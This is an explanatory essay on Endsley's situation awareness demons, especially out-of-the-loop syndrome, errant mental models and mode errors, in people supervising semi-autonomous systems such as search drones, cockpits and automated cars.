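# Endsley's Situation Awareness Demons and Semi-Autonomous Systems

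## Situation awareness and the eight demons

Situation awareness (SA), also called "situational awareness", is a person's knowledge of what is in the system or place they are responsible for, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Military pilots used the term before researchers did, and it has since spread from aviation to air traffic control, power plants, medicine, oil drilling and driving. The most widely used definition comes from Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force. Endsley also helped to compile a list of eight recurring causes of poor SA. Endsley, Bolté and Jones (2003) named these causes the SA demons in *Designing for Situation Awareness*.

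A demon is a condition of the work, the equipment or the operator's state of mind that undermines situation awareness. Examples include a flashing light that draws the eye away from a more serious warning and a procedure that makes people remember a figure from an earlier screen. Designers create many of these conditions by accident and can reduce most of them, so they can use the list to check their designs. The list is particularly useful for semi-autonomous systems, which do part of a task by themselves and rely on a person to supervise, decide or take over.

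### A search with four drones

Suppose a kayaker has gone missing on a river at dusk. One operator supervises four small drones, which fly themselves along search lines over the banks and send back video. Her screen shows a map, four video feeds, battery readings and a list of alerts.

Endsley divides SA into three levels. At Level 1, perception, the operator notices the things that matter and their state. For example, the operator notices that Drone 3 has 40% of its battery left and is searching far upstream, that Drone 1 has 31% and is close to the launch point, and that the wind is blowing upstream.

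Level 2 is comprehension, or working out what those facts mean for the task. Drone 3 will have to fly home against the wind, which will take eight minutes and use 3% of the battery each minute, or 24% in total. The rules also require it to land with 10% in reserve. Although the battery looks nearly half full, only 6% of its capacity is left for searching.

Level 3 is projection. Searching uses 2% of the battery a minute, so drone 3 must turn back in three minutes, and a stretch of bank will go unsearched unless another drone takes it over. An operator who foresees this can reassign the stretch now, rather than learning of the problem from an alert when it is getting dark.

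The levels build on one another, though people do not move through them in strict order. Someone who understands that the wind matters, for example, will check the wind reading more often. Endsley's formal definition also limits SA to a certain volume of space and time. The operator needs to know about a helicopter that will cross the river in two minutes, but not about every aircraft in the county.

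Attention is the first limit on her ability to reach any of these levels. She cannot watch four videos closely at once, so whenever she looks at one thing, she misses something elsewhere. The second limit is working memory, the small store in which people hold and combine the information they are using. If the police tell her by radio that they have already walked the east bank, and the map has no place to record it, she has to remember it while doing everything else.

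Mental models and schemata help people get round these limits. A mental model is a person's internal account of how something works, and an operator with a good model of her drones knows without calculation that a headwind shortens the search. Schemata are familiar types of situation, learned from experience, that let people recognise a case at a glance. An orange shape turning slowly in an eddy suggests a life jacket to someone who has seen one before. Endsley's firm, SA Technologies, warned in slides presented in 2000 that practised, automatic behaviour takes little attention but leaves people less aware of cues they have not met before.

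Goals decide which information counts as relevant. In a talk to the offshore energy industry, reported in JPT's *Complexity Decreases Situation Awareness, Increases Human Error*, Endsley said that a person's goals follow from their role, so a driller and a drilling engineer look for different things on the same rig and interpret them differently. Goals direct attention from the top down, but bright, loud or moving things also draw it from the bottom up. Sometimes they should. For example, a thermal alert should be able to interrupt an operator absorbed in battery planning. The SA Technologies slides describe a constant alternation between the two. Operators need both, because they would miss surprises if they only pursued goals and would collect data without knowing its purpose if they only reacted to signals.

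### What SA is not, and how to measure it

SA is a state of knowledge, and it is easy to confuse with related concepts such as workload, which is the demand that a task makes on a person's mental resources. The drone operator may be extremely busy and know exactly what is happening, or she may have almost nothing to do and have lost track of two drones. The two do affect each other. Adams and Pew, in *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit*, argued that staying aware is itself mental work, which competes with flying for the same resources. A person short of those resources can therefore keep performing the task for a while by letting their knowledge of the situation go out of date.

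Decision quality is also separate from SA. The operator might understand drone 3's position perfectly and still choose to keep searching because she judges a life to be worth more than a drone. The quality of her SA does not determine whether that choice is good. Endsley worries more about the reverse case, a sound decision based on poor SA. Of people who make errors, she said in the same talk that "they're often doing the right decision for what they think is happening". Better checklists will not help such people much, since they will pick the checklist that fits the situation they think they are in.

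Performance is also an unreliable measure of SA. A search can succeed even when the operator knew little, because the kayaker happened to be on the first stretch of bank searched. The theory requires only that good SA make good results more likely. A researcher who infers poor SA from a poor result therefore hasn't explained that result, a danger that critics of the concept have stressed.

Endsley measured this knowledge directly with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which she described in a 1995 article on measurement. The experimenter first analyses the operator's job to find out what the operator needs to know, and writes questions at all three levels. During a simulated mission, the experimenter freezes the simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict and blanks the displays. The operator answers a batch of questions from memory, and the mission resumes,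 usually with more freezes later. Afterwards the experimenter scores each answer right or wrong against the simulator's record of the situation at that freeze, allowing a set margin of error for quantities.

An evaluator might ask the drone operator, "Which drone will have to turn for home first, and in how many minutes?" The correct answer is drone 3, in three minutes. An operator who names drone 1 has probably read the batteries correctly, since drone 1 has the lowest charge. But drone 1 is only two minutes from the launch point and can keep searching for more than seven minutes. Her mistake is at Level 2 or 3, and questions about battery percentages alone would not have revealed it.

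The random timing and broad questions are meant to keep people from preparing for the test by watching one part of the screen. Endsley found that freezing the task for up to five or six minutes did not markedly disturb it or let memories fade before the person had answered. However, the method needs a simulation that can be stopped, which rules out most real operations. It also treats a fact as missing if the operator doesn't have it in memory, even if she could have looked it up in a second.

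### From controlling to supervising

A pilot who flies one of the drones with a joystick gets much of her SA from flying it. When a gust pushes the drone sideways, she sees the picture drift and corrects for it. After ten minutes of this, she knows how strong the wind is without having read a number.

When the autopilot takes over, it makes those corrections itself. The symbol on the map stays on its line, and the only sign of the wind is a battery that drains a little faster than planned. The operator now gets her feedback indirectly, through whatever the designers chose to display. *Human-Drone Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Cohorts of Collaborating Drones* (2020), a paper on the design of an emergency-response system, classifies communication by sender and recipient, and it assigns SA support to the channel from drones to people. If that channel omits something, the operator has few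 other ways to learn it.

Her work has changed as well. She now sets goals, watches, and steps in when something goes wrong, while a computer handles the moment-to-moment control. Engineers call this supervisory control. Adams and Pew saw the same shift in airline cockpits, where automation was moving pilots from doing the work to overseeing it. The operator intervenes rarely, and usually in difficult cases, because the machine handles the easy ones. She may not touch the controls for an hour. Then a drone loses its satellite signal under a bridge, and before she can fly it she has to work out how high it is, which way it is facing and what it was doing.

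Automation can still be worthwhile despite these problems. Flight management systems, for example, are the computers that steer an airliner along its programmed route. According to the SA Technologies slides, they have greatly improved the accuracy of navigation but created a new potential for catastrophic error, for instance when a crew programs the computer wrongly. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan identified ten problems of human supervisory control in military networks. These include information overload and measuring complexity, which are both close to Endsley's demons, and deciding how much to automate.

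Engineers express that last quantity as the degree of automation, which is how much of the sensing, analysis, decision and action the machine does. The four parts can vary independently. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), who proposed this division, gave the example of a system that could be highly automated in gathering information but hardly at all in choosing what to do with it. A drone that marks every warm shape in its video but waits for orders is such a system. For decisions and actions they used a ten-step scale, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. The middle of the scale matters most for supervision. At step five the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At step six it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before it acts, and at step seven it acts first and informs the person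 afterwards.

The difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop falls between steps five and six. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot proceed until a person has decided. For example, Drone 4 detects something orange, hovers, and waits for the operator to approve a closer look. With a human on the loop, the machine decides and acts while a person watches and may intervene, so Drone 4 descends by itself and the operator can call it back. Some research on rescue drones, including *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), assumes a human on the loop, because one person who had to approve every move of several drones would soon delay them all.

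The change demands more SA than it may appear to. A request for approval draws the operator's attention to the case. When she is on the loop, the system proceeds unless she objects, so without any prompt she has to know enough about drone 4 to object before it finishes descending.

Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload in a Passive Air Traffic Control Task*, studied people in a similar position. Twenty air traffic controllers watched re-creations of real incidents without controlling the aircraft, and answered questions about the traffic at two points. This design can reveal what watchers miss, but an experimenter would also need people controlling the same traffic by hand to measure how much is missed because of watching without control.

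### Where the list came from

Endsley set out the three levels in 1988 and developed them into a full theory in a 1995 article, *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*. The article presents attention and working memory as the main limits on SA and discusses the effects of workload, stress, complexity and automation, so it already contains much of what the demons are based on. It also introduces a classification of SA errors, which Endsley covered separately in a short paper the same year, *A Taxonomy of Situation Awareness Errors*.

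Medical researchers later applied the classification to 200 incidents in anesthesia and critical care. Their table, *Endsley's taxonomy of Situation Awareness errors*, lists the errors at each level. At Level 1, the data may be unavailable or hard to detect, or the person may fail to monitor them, misperceive them or forget them. At Level 2, the person may lack a mental model, use the wrong one or rely too heavily on default values. The drone operator would rely too heavily on a default value if she assumed that a drone was at its usual height when a colleague had lowered it. At Level 3, the person may again lack a mental model, or may project a current trend too far. The operator would do the latter if she expected drone 3's battery to keep falling at 2% a minute after the drone had turned into the wind.

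The classification records the point at which someone's knowledge failed but gives much less information about why. "Failure to monitor" covers an operator who was staring at one video, an operator with too many videos to watch, and an operator who had stopped checking because the drones never went wrong. These causes need different remedies, and the later list of demons separates them.

Jones and Endsley (1996), in *Sources of Situation Awareness Errors in Aviation*, used the three levels to sort errors in reports from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential American scheme through which pilots and controllers report incidents. They placed 76% of the errors at perception, 20% at comprehension and about 4% at projection. The result is a good reason to examine displays and alarms first, because most of these people never had the right facts to reason from. It is weaker evidence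 about how common each kind of error is. The reports are voluntary, and a pilot can easily recall missing an altitude reading, whereas someone who misunderstood the situation may never have found out. An error in perception also tends to cause errors at the higher levels, so it is hard to tell whether the person would have understood the right facts. The reports also describe cockpits from the early 1990s or before, which had less automation to misunderstand.

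The eight demons appear together under that name in the 2003 book by Endsley, Bolté and Jones. The 1995 article, which is the right source for the theory, sometimes gets credit for the list too. The mistake is understandable because the article covers much of the material and many papers cite it, including *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020). The paper on cohorts of collaborating drones cites the book.

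In the second edition of *Designing for Situation Awareness*, Endsley and Jones (2012) give each of the eight demons its own heading in a chapter called "SA Demons: The Enemies of Situation Awareness". That edition also adds a chapter on unmanned and remotely operated vehicles. The third edition (Endsley and Jones, 2025) keeps the demons chapter, expands the automation chapter to include AI, and adds a chapter on driving.

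| Demon | What goes wrong | SA level it mainly harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attentional tunneling | The operator fixes on one source of information and stops checking the others | 1 |
| Requisite memory trap | The design works only if the operator holds too much in working memory | 1 |
| Workload, anxiety, fatigue and other stressors (WAFOS) | Strain reduces the attention and working memory the operator has to spend | 1, then 2 and 3 |
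| Data overload | Data arrive faster than the operator can take them in | 1 |
| Misplaced salience | The display makes unimportant things conspicuous or important things inconspicuous | 1 |
| Complexity creep | Features and modes accumulate until operators can no longer understand the system | 2 and 3 |
| Errant mental model | The operator has a wrong or incomplete idea of how the system works or what state it is in | 2 and 3 |
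| Out-of-the-loop syndrome | The operator loses track of an automated system and is slow to notice or fix its failures | 2, and 1 where the design hides information |

The right-hand column is approximate. The memory trap is listed at Level 1 because Endsley's taxonomy counts forgetting as a failure of perception, but a forgotten fact is also unavailable for comprehension. The demons also overlap. In JPT's account of her talk, Endsley discussed inadequate mental models just before the demons, and complexity creep caused harm largely by making a good mental model harder to form.

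Seven of the eight demons can affect someone who does everything by hand. A driver in an old car can stare too long at a road sign, forget a turning or misunderstand the choke. The eighth, out-of-the-loop syndrome, can occur only when a machine is doing the work.

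## Out-of-the-loop syndrome: losing track of a system that runs itself

Out-of-the-loop syndrome is a loss of awareness of an automated system's state, which leaves the person responsible for the system slow to notice or fix its failures. Researchers more often call it the out-of-the-loop performance problem. The loop is the cycle of seeing what a system does, correcting it and seeing the result. A person is out of the loop when an autopilot, for example, runs that cycle instead.

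Losing track of the system does little harm while everything works. Suppose one of Drone 2's motors begins to lose power. The autopilot compensates by opening the throttle on that motor, and the drone stays on course on the map. Twenty minutes later the throttle is fully open, the drone tips and starts to sink towards the river, and an alarm sounds. The operator has a few seconds to work out which drone is in trouble and why, and decide what to do.

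SA Technologies divides the problem into detecting that a system has failed and understanding its state. Slides on a NASA training site similarly separate noticing that something is wrong from understanding what is wrong. A louder alarm would help an operator who never noticed Drone 2 sinking, but not one who noticed at once, blamed the wind and ordered the drone to climb.

### How people lose track

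*A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018) gives three causes of the syndrome: people monitor the system less, process information passively, and receive different feedback.

People look less often at things that seem to take care of themselves. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews studies in which operators using automation made fewer eye movements to the raw information than operators working by hand. Much of this is sensible. If Drone 2 can hold its own height, the operator can study the video from Drone 4, which is one reason for having an autopilot. But she will probably be looking elsewhere when Drone 2 stops holding its height.

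Passive processing can affect even an operator who looks at the right display. To plan a search route herself, she has to compare alternatives, predict how long each will take and later check her predictions. If a computer plans the route and she only agrees to it, she can skip all of that and still have the route in front of her. Gouraud and colleagues report that air traffic controllers in a study by Endsley and Rodgers, who watched recorded traffic without controlling it, were poor at detecting conflicts between aircraft. Willems and Truitt found that controllers in a similar passive task answered questions about the traffic more slowly and remembered less of it as the traffic grew heavier.

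The third cause is a change in the feedback the equipment gives, which Endsley's slides say can be intentional or unintentional. A designer might deliberately leave the throttle settings off the drone operator's screen to keep it simple, but never consider that the autopilot also hides the sideways pull of a weak motor.

Automation that corrects for a fault can also conceal it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose engine gradually failed while the autopilot compensated. The crew did not know about the engine until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The aircraft then stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. A crew flying by hand would have felt the force needed to keep the aircraft straight increase as the engine failed.

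The three causes often occur together, which makes it hard to say how much each contributes, but they call for different remedies. For example, a throttle display would restore the missing feedback about Drone 2, but the operator would still have to look at it.

### Complacency, automation bias, mind wandering and skill loss

Of the problems that resemble out-of-the-loop syndrome or contribute to it, complacency is the closest. MITRE's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021), a review of research on complacency, cites the Aviation Safety Reporting System's definition of it as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Complacency can cause an operator to monitor too little, and out-of-the-loop syndrome is the ignorance that results. An operator who isn't complacent can also lose track of the system, for instance because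 her screen never showed the throttle.

The word "unjustified" makes complacency hard to diagnose. If an autopilot has held its altitude on a thousand flights, it is unclear how often a careful operator should check it. Investigators tend to ask this only after a failure, when checking too rarely to have caught it looks like negligence.

The first experimental evidence of complacency came from Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in 1993. Their participants, who were not pilots, had three tasks in a simulated flight: tracking a target, managing fuel and monitoring the engine systems for faults. When participants monitored the engines without automation, they detected more than 70% of the faults. In another condition, automation monitored the engines, and participants had to catch the faults it missed while they did the tracking and fuel tasks. Their detection rate fell substantially, but not when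 supervising the automation was their only task. Gouraud and colleagues note that this suggests complacency depends on how people divide their attention. The participants seem to have given less attention to the engines because that task appeared to require the least from them.

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output despite available evidence against it. Suppose the software on Drone 4 labels an orange shape as a traffic cone. The operator sees on the thermal camera that the shape is warm but accepts the label anyway. She has the information she needs but gives it too little weight, so she isn't out of the loop. Researchers also include errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine did not prompt them. These are harder to separate from out-of-the-loop syndrome because a person who waits for prompts has usually stopped checking as well.

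Mind wandering is thinking about something unrelated to the task. It happens even without automation, and took up between 24% and 60% of people's time in the studies that Gouraud and colleagues reviewed. But automation may increase it. Casner and Schooler asked pilots flying simulated approaches to report their thoughts at set moments. The pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation, when they were not interacting with the system. They tended to think about other things instead of using the spare time to plan ahead. Gouraud and colleagues suggest that complacency may free attention for unrelated thoughts, but they add that mind wandering could instead make people more ready to trust the machine.

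Operators lose skill more slowly than they lose track of a system. An operator might know that Drone 2 has a weak motor, which way it is facing and where it could land, and still crash it because she hasn't flown by hand for a year. A week in a simulator might restore her flying skill, but she wouldn't learn from it what Drone 2 is doing this evening. Loss of skill and loss of awareness often appear together in accident reports because both become apparent when a person takes over.

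### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation can leave people with a job they cannot do. She wrote mainly about process plants, such as chemical works, and took some examples from aircraft cockpits. She observed that engineers often automate because they consider the operator unreliable, yet the more advanced the automation, the more may depend on the remaining operator.

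Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator usually has two jobs left, checking that the automation is working and taking over when it isn't.

Taking over requires manual skill, which deteriorates without practice. Bainbridge cited studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new setting with very few actions, while inexperienced ones overshot and swung back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years watching the automation may have become inexperienced again. They will then also find it hard to tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction.

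Diagnosing a fault requires knowing how the plant behaves. Operators develop this knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, and they remember it best if they use it often. The automated plants of the early 1980s still had operators who had once run them by hand. Bainbridge warned that the plants depended on these operators' skills, and that later generations could not be expected to have them.

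The operator must also know the current state of the process. This knowledge is the closest Bainbridge comes to what Endsley later called situation awareness. Bainbridge described it as a store of predictions and decisions about the process, which takes time to build. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to immediately take over from a computer doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

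These demands also come at a bad time, because people mostly take over when something is wrong and the process needs unusual treatment. Bainbridge concluded that the operator then needs more skill and a lighter load than average, whereas automation tends to provide the reverse.

Bainbridge argued that close monitoring cannot be relied on to keep the operator ready. Research on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm can monitor it instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

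Bainbridge also saw a difficulty in checking the computer's decisions. If engineers installed the computer because it decides faster and considers more than a person can, the operator cannot verify each decision as it happens. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable, and may not know what an acceptable result is. Bainbridge therefore described the overall situation as a paradox, in which automation gives people a task that only someone already in control can do.

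Bainbridge based this argument on earlier studies and on reasoning about the work, and some of its steps are stronger than others. The point about skill is hard to dispute. The half-hour limit applies to displays where almost nothing happens, so it fits a quiet control panel better than four moving videos of a riverbank. The claim about checking decisions is too strong for many systems, because people can often recognise a bad result even when they can't calculate a good one. For example, the drone operator can see that a search route runs into a bridge even though she can't reproduce the calculations behind it.

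The paradox also assumes that a person has to take over. Bainbridge acknowledged that the machine can shut itself down where stopping is simple and inexpensive. She was most concerned about processes that someone must stabilise before anyone can stop them, such as an aircraft in flight. For failures that develop within seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary, and that engineers should not build the process if they could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

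### Experiments on control and recovery

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) tested whether loss of SA accompanied slow recovery from automation failure. Participants did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that draws conclusions from stored rules. Endsley and Kiris varied how much control participants kept over the decisions, then made the expert system fail. Low SA accompanied slower decisions after the failure. People with intermediate control kept more SA and recovered better than people under full automation.

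Endsley and Kiris thought the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely reason for the loss of situation awareness (SA). The experiment supports this explanation but does not prove it, because a person with less control over a decision may also trust the system more and check it less often, and either change could lower SA.

Kaber and Endsley then asked whether it matters which part of a task the machine does. They divided control into four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They defined ten levels of automation by assigning each function to the person, the computer or both. Thirty university students worked with these levels on a simulation in which coloured boxes of different sizes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. The students earned rewards for eliminating boxes and lost points for those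 that reached the centre. The students needed a strategy because they could not eliminate every box in time.

Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times at random moments and the student had to work by hand for a minute. In the other two, the experimenters froze the simulation three times and asked SAGAT questions about perception, comprehension and projection. The table shows what the person and the computer each did at each level, and the main results. It omits monitoring because they shared it at every level from 2 to 9.

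| Level | Who generates options | Who selects | Who implements | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Most boxes missed |
| 2. Action support | Person | Person | Both | Many boxes handled |
| 3. Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer | Many boxes handled; poor recovery |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Person | Both | Fewer boxes handled than at 2 and 3 |
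| 5. Decision support | Both | Person | Computer | Fewer boxes handled than at 2 and 3 |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Fewer boxes handled than at 2 and 3; better comprehension |
| 7. Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer | Very few boxes missed |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer | Very few boxes missed; better comprehension; poor recovery |
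| 9. Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer | Better comprehension |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Better comprehension |

Recovery was worst at levels 3 and 8, where students queued up boxes in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley suggested that the students were concentrating on future boxes and so overlooked what was happening at that moment, including the computer's failure. The full account, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), concludes more broadly that automating implementation helped performance most in normal conditions, but taking people out of implementation harmed their recovery when the automation failed.

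The SA results do not fit a simple account of the syndrome. The levels of automation differed significantly only in comprehension, which was better when the computer helped select options or selected them alone. Even students under full automation understood the state of the task better than students working by hand. Kaber and Endsley attributed this to lower workload, since people who did not have to choose among boxes had more time to look at them.

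The students could therefore understand a situation well while a machine ran it, at least for ten minutes in a task that filled the screen with moving objects. They had little chance to get bored. The experiment also shows that people can have good SA and still recover poorly, as students did at level 8 despite good comprehension scores on SAGAT. A short freeze may measure what a person knows about the boxes but not whether they are ready to act on it.

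### Does more automation make failures worse?

In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments of this kind in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. They ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation. A system ranked higher than another if it did more at the same stage of the work, or if its automation extended to later stages, such as choosing an action rather than only analysing information.

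For each experiment, the researchers then calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of whether two rankings agree. It is +1 if every increase in automation goes with a higher score and −1 if every increase goes with a lower one. A value near zero means no consistent relation. Averaged over the experiments, tau was 0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance when people had to take over after a failure, and −0.29 for SA. More automation thus tended to go with better routine performance, but with lower SA and worse performance after a failure. The harm was most likely when automation went from helping people analyse information to helping them select an action.

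The pattern is known as the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall further. The results varied a good deal around the average, though, and some experiments found no relation between automation and performance after failure. The result for SA barely reached statistical significance (one-tailed p = 0.049). Some experimenters measured SA by asking people direct questions, but others inferred poor SA from mistakes, so it is less surprising that SA and performance fell together.

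Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, objected to applying these results to complex workplaces. They pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments included participants who were not students. Two of these used military personnel, one group on tasks outside their expertise and the other on a futuristic task that only partly matched it. The other two tested air traffic controllers and airline pilots. Jamieson and Skraaning found little sign of the trade-off across the four experiments. The experiment with controllers, by Metzger and Parasuraman, had a tau of zero on every measure.

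They also ran their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear power plant operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scale simulator. The plant's procedures had four levels of automation. The operators' SA improved as automation increased, but their task performance and workload did not differ significantly between levels. The effect on SA was large, with a partial eta-squared of 0.30, which compares the variation due to automation with the variation left unexplained.

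The nuclear result is strong evidence against the idea that more automation always lowers SA, because the participants were professionals in a realistic setting and their SA rose with more automation. It is much weaker evidence about recovery. Jamieson and Skraaning's comparison gives no figure for how well the nuclear operators took over after an automation failure, and only one of the four earlier experiments, the one with controllers, has such a figure. A tau of zero can also mean that an experiment was too small to detect a difference, a common problem when participants are scarce and expensive experts.

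Jamieson and Skraaning also objected to the ranking itself, because automation in real workplaces comes in many separate parts that people switch on in different combinations. They cited a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration which found that several airlines had tried to define strict levels for the cockpit and then abandoned them. Pilots can select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management system independently, so no single scale fits all the combinations.

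Their paper was a response to Kaber, who had also raised concerns that the results of individual experiments were inconsistent but still thought levels of automation were useful. Endsley continued to defend them too. In her 2018 slides, she keeps level of automation as a central design choice, but specifies it separately for each function and allows it to change over time. This answers part of the objection about ranking, but it also makes a general prediction harder to test, because "more automation" no longer refers to one quantity.

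Others have treated the trade-off as settled despite the disagreement. Johnson (2025), writing on industrial work, cites the meta-analysis as showing clear trade-offs between routine performance and recovery. The evidence justifies that description for students in laboratory tasks, but it is too thin to support a firm conclusion either way for experienced professionals.

### The automation conundrum

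Endsley called the general problem an "automation conundrum" in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). As engineers automate more of a system and make the automation more reliable and robust (able to handle a wide range of conditions), the people overseeing it have less SA and are less likely to be able to take over when needed. If the conundrum holds, engineers cannot rely on a human supervisor to cover the failures that remain.

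Test drives of automated cars show how the supervisor's job changes as automation becomes more reliable. According to figures Endsley took from reports filed in California, Mercedes-Benz's test cars drove 4.5 miles for every disengagement of the automation in 2017. That is nine minutes at 30 miles an hour, so the person in the car had to intervene constantly and had good reason to watch the road. Google's cars drove 5,596 miles per disengagement that year, up from 1,244 in 2015. At the same speed, 5,596 miles takes about 187 hours, so the person in the car could work for a month without being needed.

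The conundrum makes one claim about the amount of automation and another about its reliability, and the evidence for each is different. The meta-analysis supports the claim about amount on average, but the nuclear operators and Kaber and Endsley's students are exceptions for SA. The claim about reliability rests more on vigilance research. Gouraud and colleagues describe a laboratory task in which people detected signals much more often when the signals were more common. Failures become rarer as a machine improves, which suggests that operators would be more likely to miss each one. Bainbridge's point about skill also suggests that reliability makes takeovers harder, because an operator who rarely takes over gets little practice.

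The decline depends partly on what people do with the attention they save, and neither body of research shows that it is inevitable. A review of driving research, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), found that with both systems, drivers' SA deteriorated compared with manual driving if they took up tasks unrelated to driving. The review also noted that highly automated driving lets people turn to other tasks, whereas adaptive cruise control manages only speed and distance, so the driver still has to attend to the road.

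Studies of partly automated cars, which steer and control their speed but require supervision, also conflict. This led Vasta and Biondi (2025) to undertake a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*. Some earlier studies had found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others had found workload similar to that of manual driving. Some had recorded a marked increase in glances away from the road, but not all agreed. The conundrum is therefore better understood as a tendency than as a law, and designers should expect it and test for it.

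A system can become safer even as its operator becomes much worse at recovering from failures. Suppose a drone's autopilot fails once in 100 flights and the operator saves the drone nine times out of ten. Together they lose one drone in 1,000 flights. A better autopilot fails once in 1,000 flights, but the operator is now so far out of the loop that she saves the drone only half the time. Together they now lose one drone in 2,000 flights.

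A safety engineer who assumed that the operator was as reliable as before would combine her old success rate with the new autopilot's failure rate and predict one loss in 10,000 flights. The true rate would be five times as high. Relying on that prediction, the team might send the drones over a crowded beach or give the operator eight of them to watch.

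## Errant mental models and complexity creep: misunderstanding the machine

An operator with an errant mental model has the wrong idea of how a machine works or what it is currently doing, so she can look at the right display at the right moment and still draw the wrong conclusion. Complexity creep, the gradual accumulation of features and modes, makes such mistakes more likely.

### No model, a wrong model and the wrong mode

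A person's mental model of a system is general knowledge that lasts from day to day. The National Academies' *Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams* (2022) distinguishes it from a situation model, which represents the current state and needs constant updating. The demon covers errors in both. The drone operator's mental model includes the fact that a headwind drains the battery, and her situation model includes this evening's wind.

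Each of her drones might have a height setting with two modes. A setting of 30 keeps the drone 30 metres above the ground directly below it in terrain mode, but 30 metres above the level of the launch point in fixed mode. The difference hardly matters along a flat riverbank, but a drone in fixed mode will fly into the slope if its route crosses a hillside that rises 40 metres above the launch point.

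An operator who has never heard of the two modes may have no model of the setting. If she knows that she doesn't understand it, she can ask someone or stay away from hills. Ignorance is more dangerous when people don't know there is anything to ask about, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilot manuals did not mention software that could push the nose down.

An operator with a wrong model believes that the number always means height above the ground. She feels no need to ask, and every flight over flat land seems to confirm her belief.

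A third operator fully understands both modes but thinks the drone is in terrain mode when a colleague has switched it to fixed. She needs a display that makes the current mode hard to overlook. More training on the height setting would not help her, because she already knows what it would teach.

### Why a wrong model survives contrary evidence

A mental model also guides what evidence people look for and how they interpret it. An operator who believes her drone follows the terrain has little reason to check its clearance over a hill. If she notices the slope filling more of the video, she may suppose the camera has zoomed in. That explanation is reasonable if the drone follows the terrain, so she keeps believing that it does.

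French investigators described this process in the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), on the crash of an Airbus A320. Drawing on psychological research, they explained that people filter signals according to the picture they already have, so a signal that conflicts with that picture has to be much stronger to get through than one that fits it. They wrote that mental images are "sometimes spectacularly resistant to discordant signals". They used the term "warning potential" for how well a piece of information can get through to someone who is attending to something else or has the wrong picture. By this standard, a display can be easy to read for a pilot who is looking for a problem and still be a poor warning.

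Success also keeps operators from noticing that their mental model is wrong. After 50 flights over flat ground, the operator has seen 50 results that fit her belief about the height setting and none that contradict it. She probably won't feel that anything is wrong, either. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) cites her meta-analysis of 37 studies, which found a very poor correlation between people's ratings of their SA and objective measurements of it. People who think their SA is poor tend to act cautiously and gather more information, but someone who is confident in a wrong model has no reason to do either.

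### Mode errors

A mode is a setting that changes what a control does or what a display means. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, started from psychologist Donald Norman's account of mode errors, in which a person takes an action suited to one mode while the device is in another. The error therefore requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine in which the same action does different things in different modes.

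Early research dealt mainly with devices such as word processors, which did nothing until the user acted. Automated cockpits are harder to follow because they can change mode by themselves, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude. A pilot can also change the mode without intending to. Sarter and Woods describe an airliner that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990 after entering a mode called "open descent", in which the engines idled and the automation ignored any altitude limits programmed earlier. One of at least three ways to enter this mode was to select a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target. The pilot did this, apparently without realising how close the aircraft was, and so had no reason to expect a change of mode or look for one. The crew discovered the change only ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with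 the engines idling.

Sarter and Woods used the term "mode awareness" for the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do. A supervisor without it can make a mode error by doing nothing, because the machine may run for a long time in a mode nobody wanted. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* attributes mode problems to misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how it behaves and being unable to predict what comes next. These causes correspond fairly closely to Endsley's three levels of SA.

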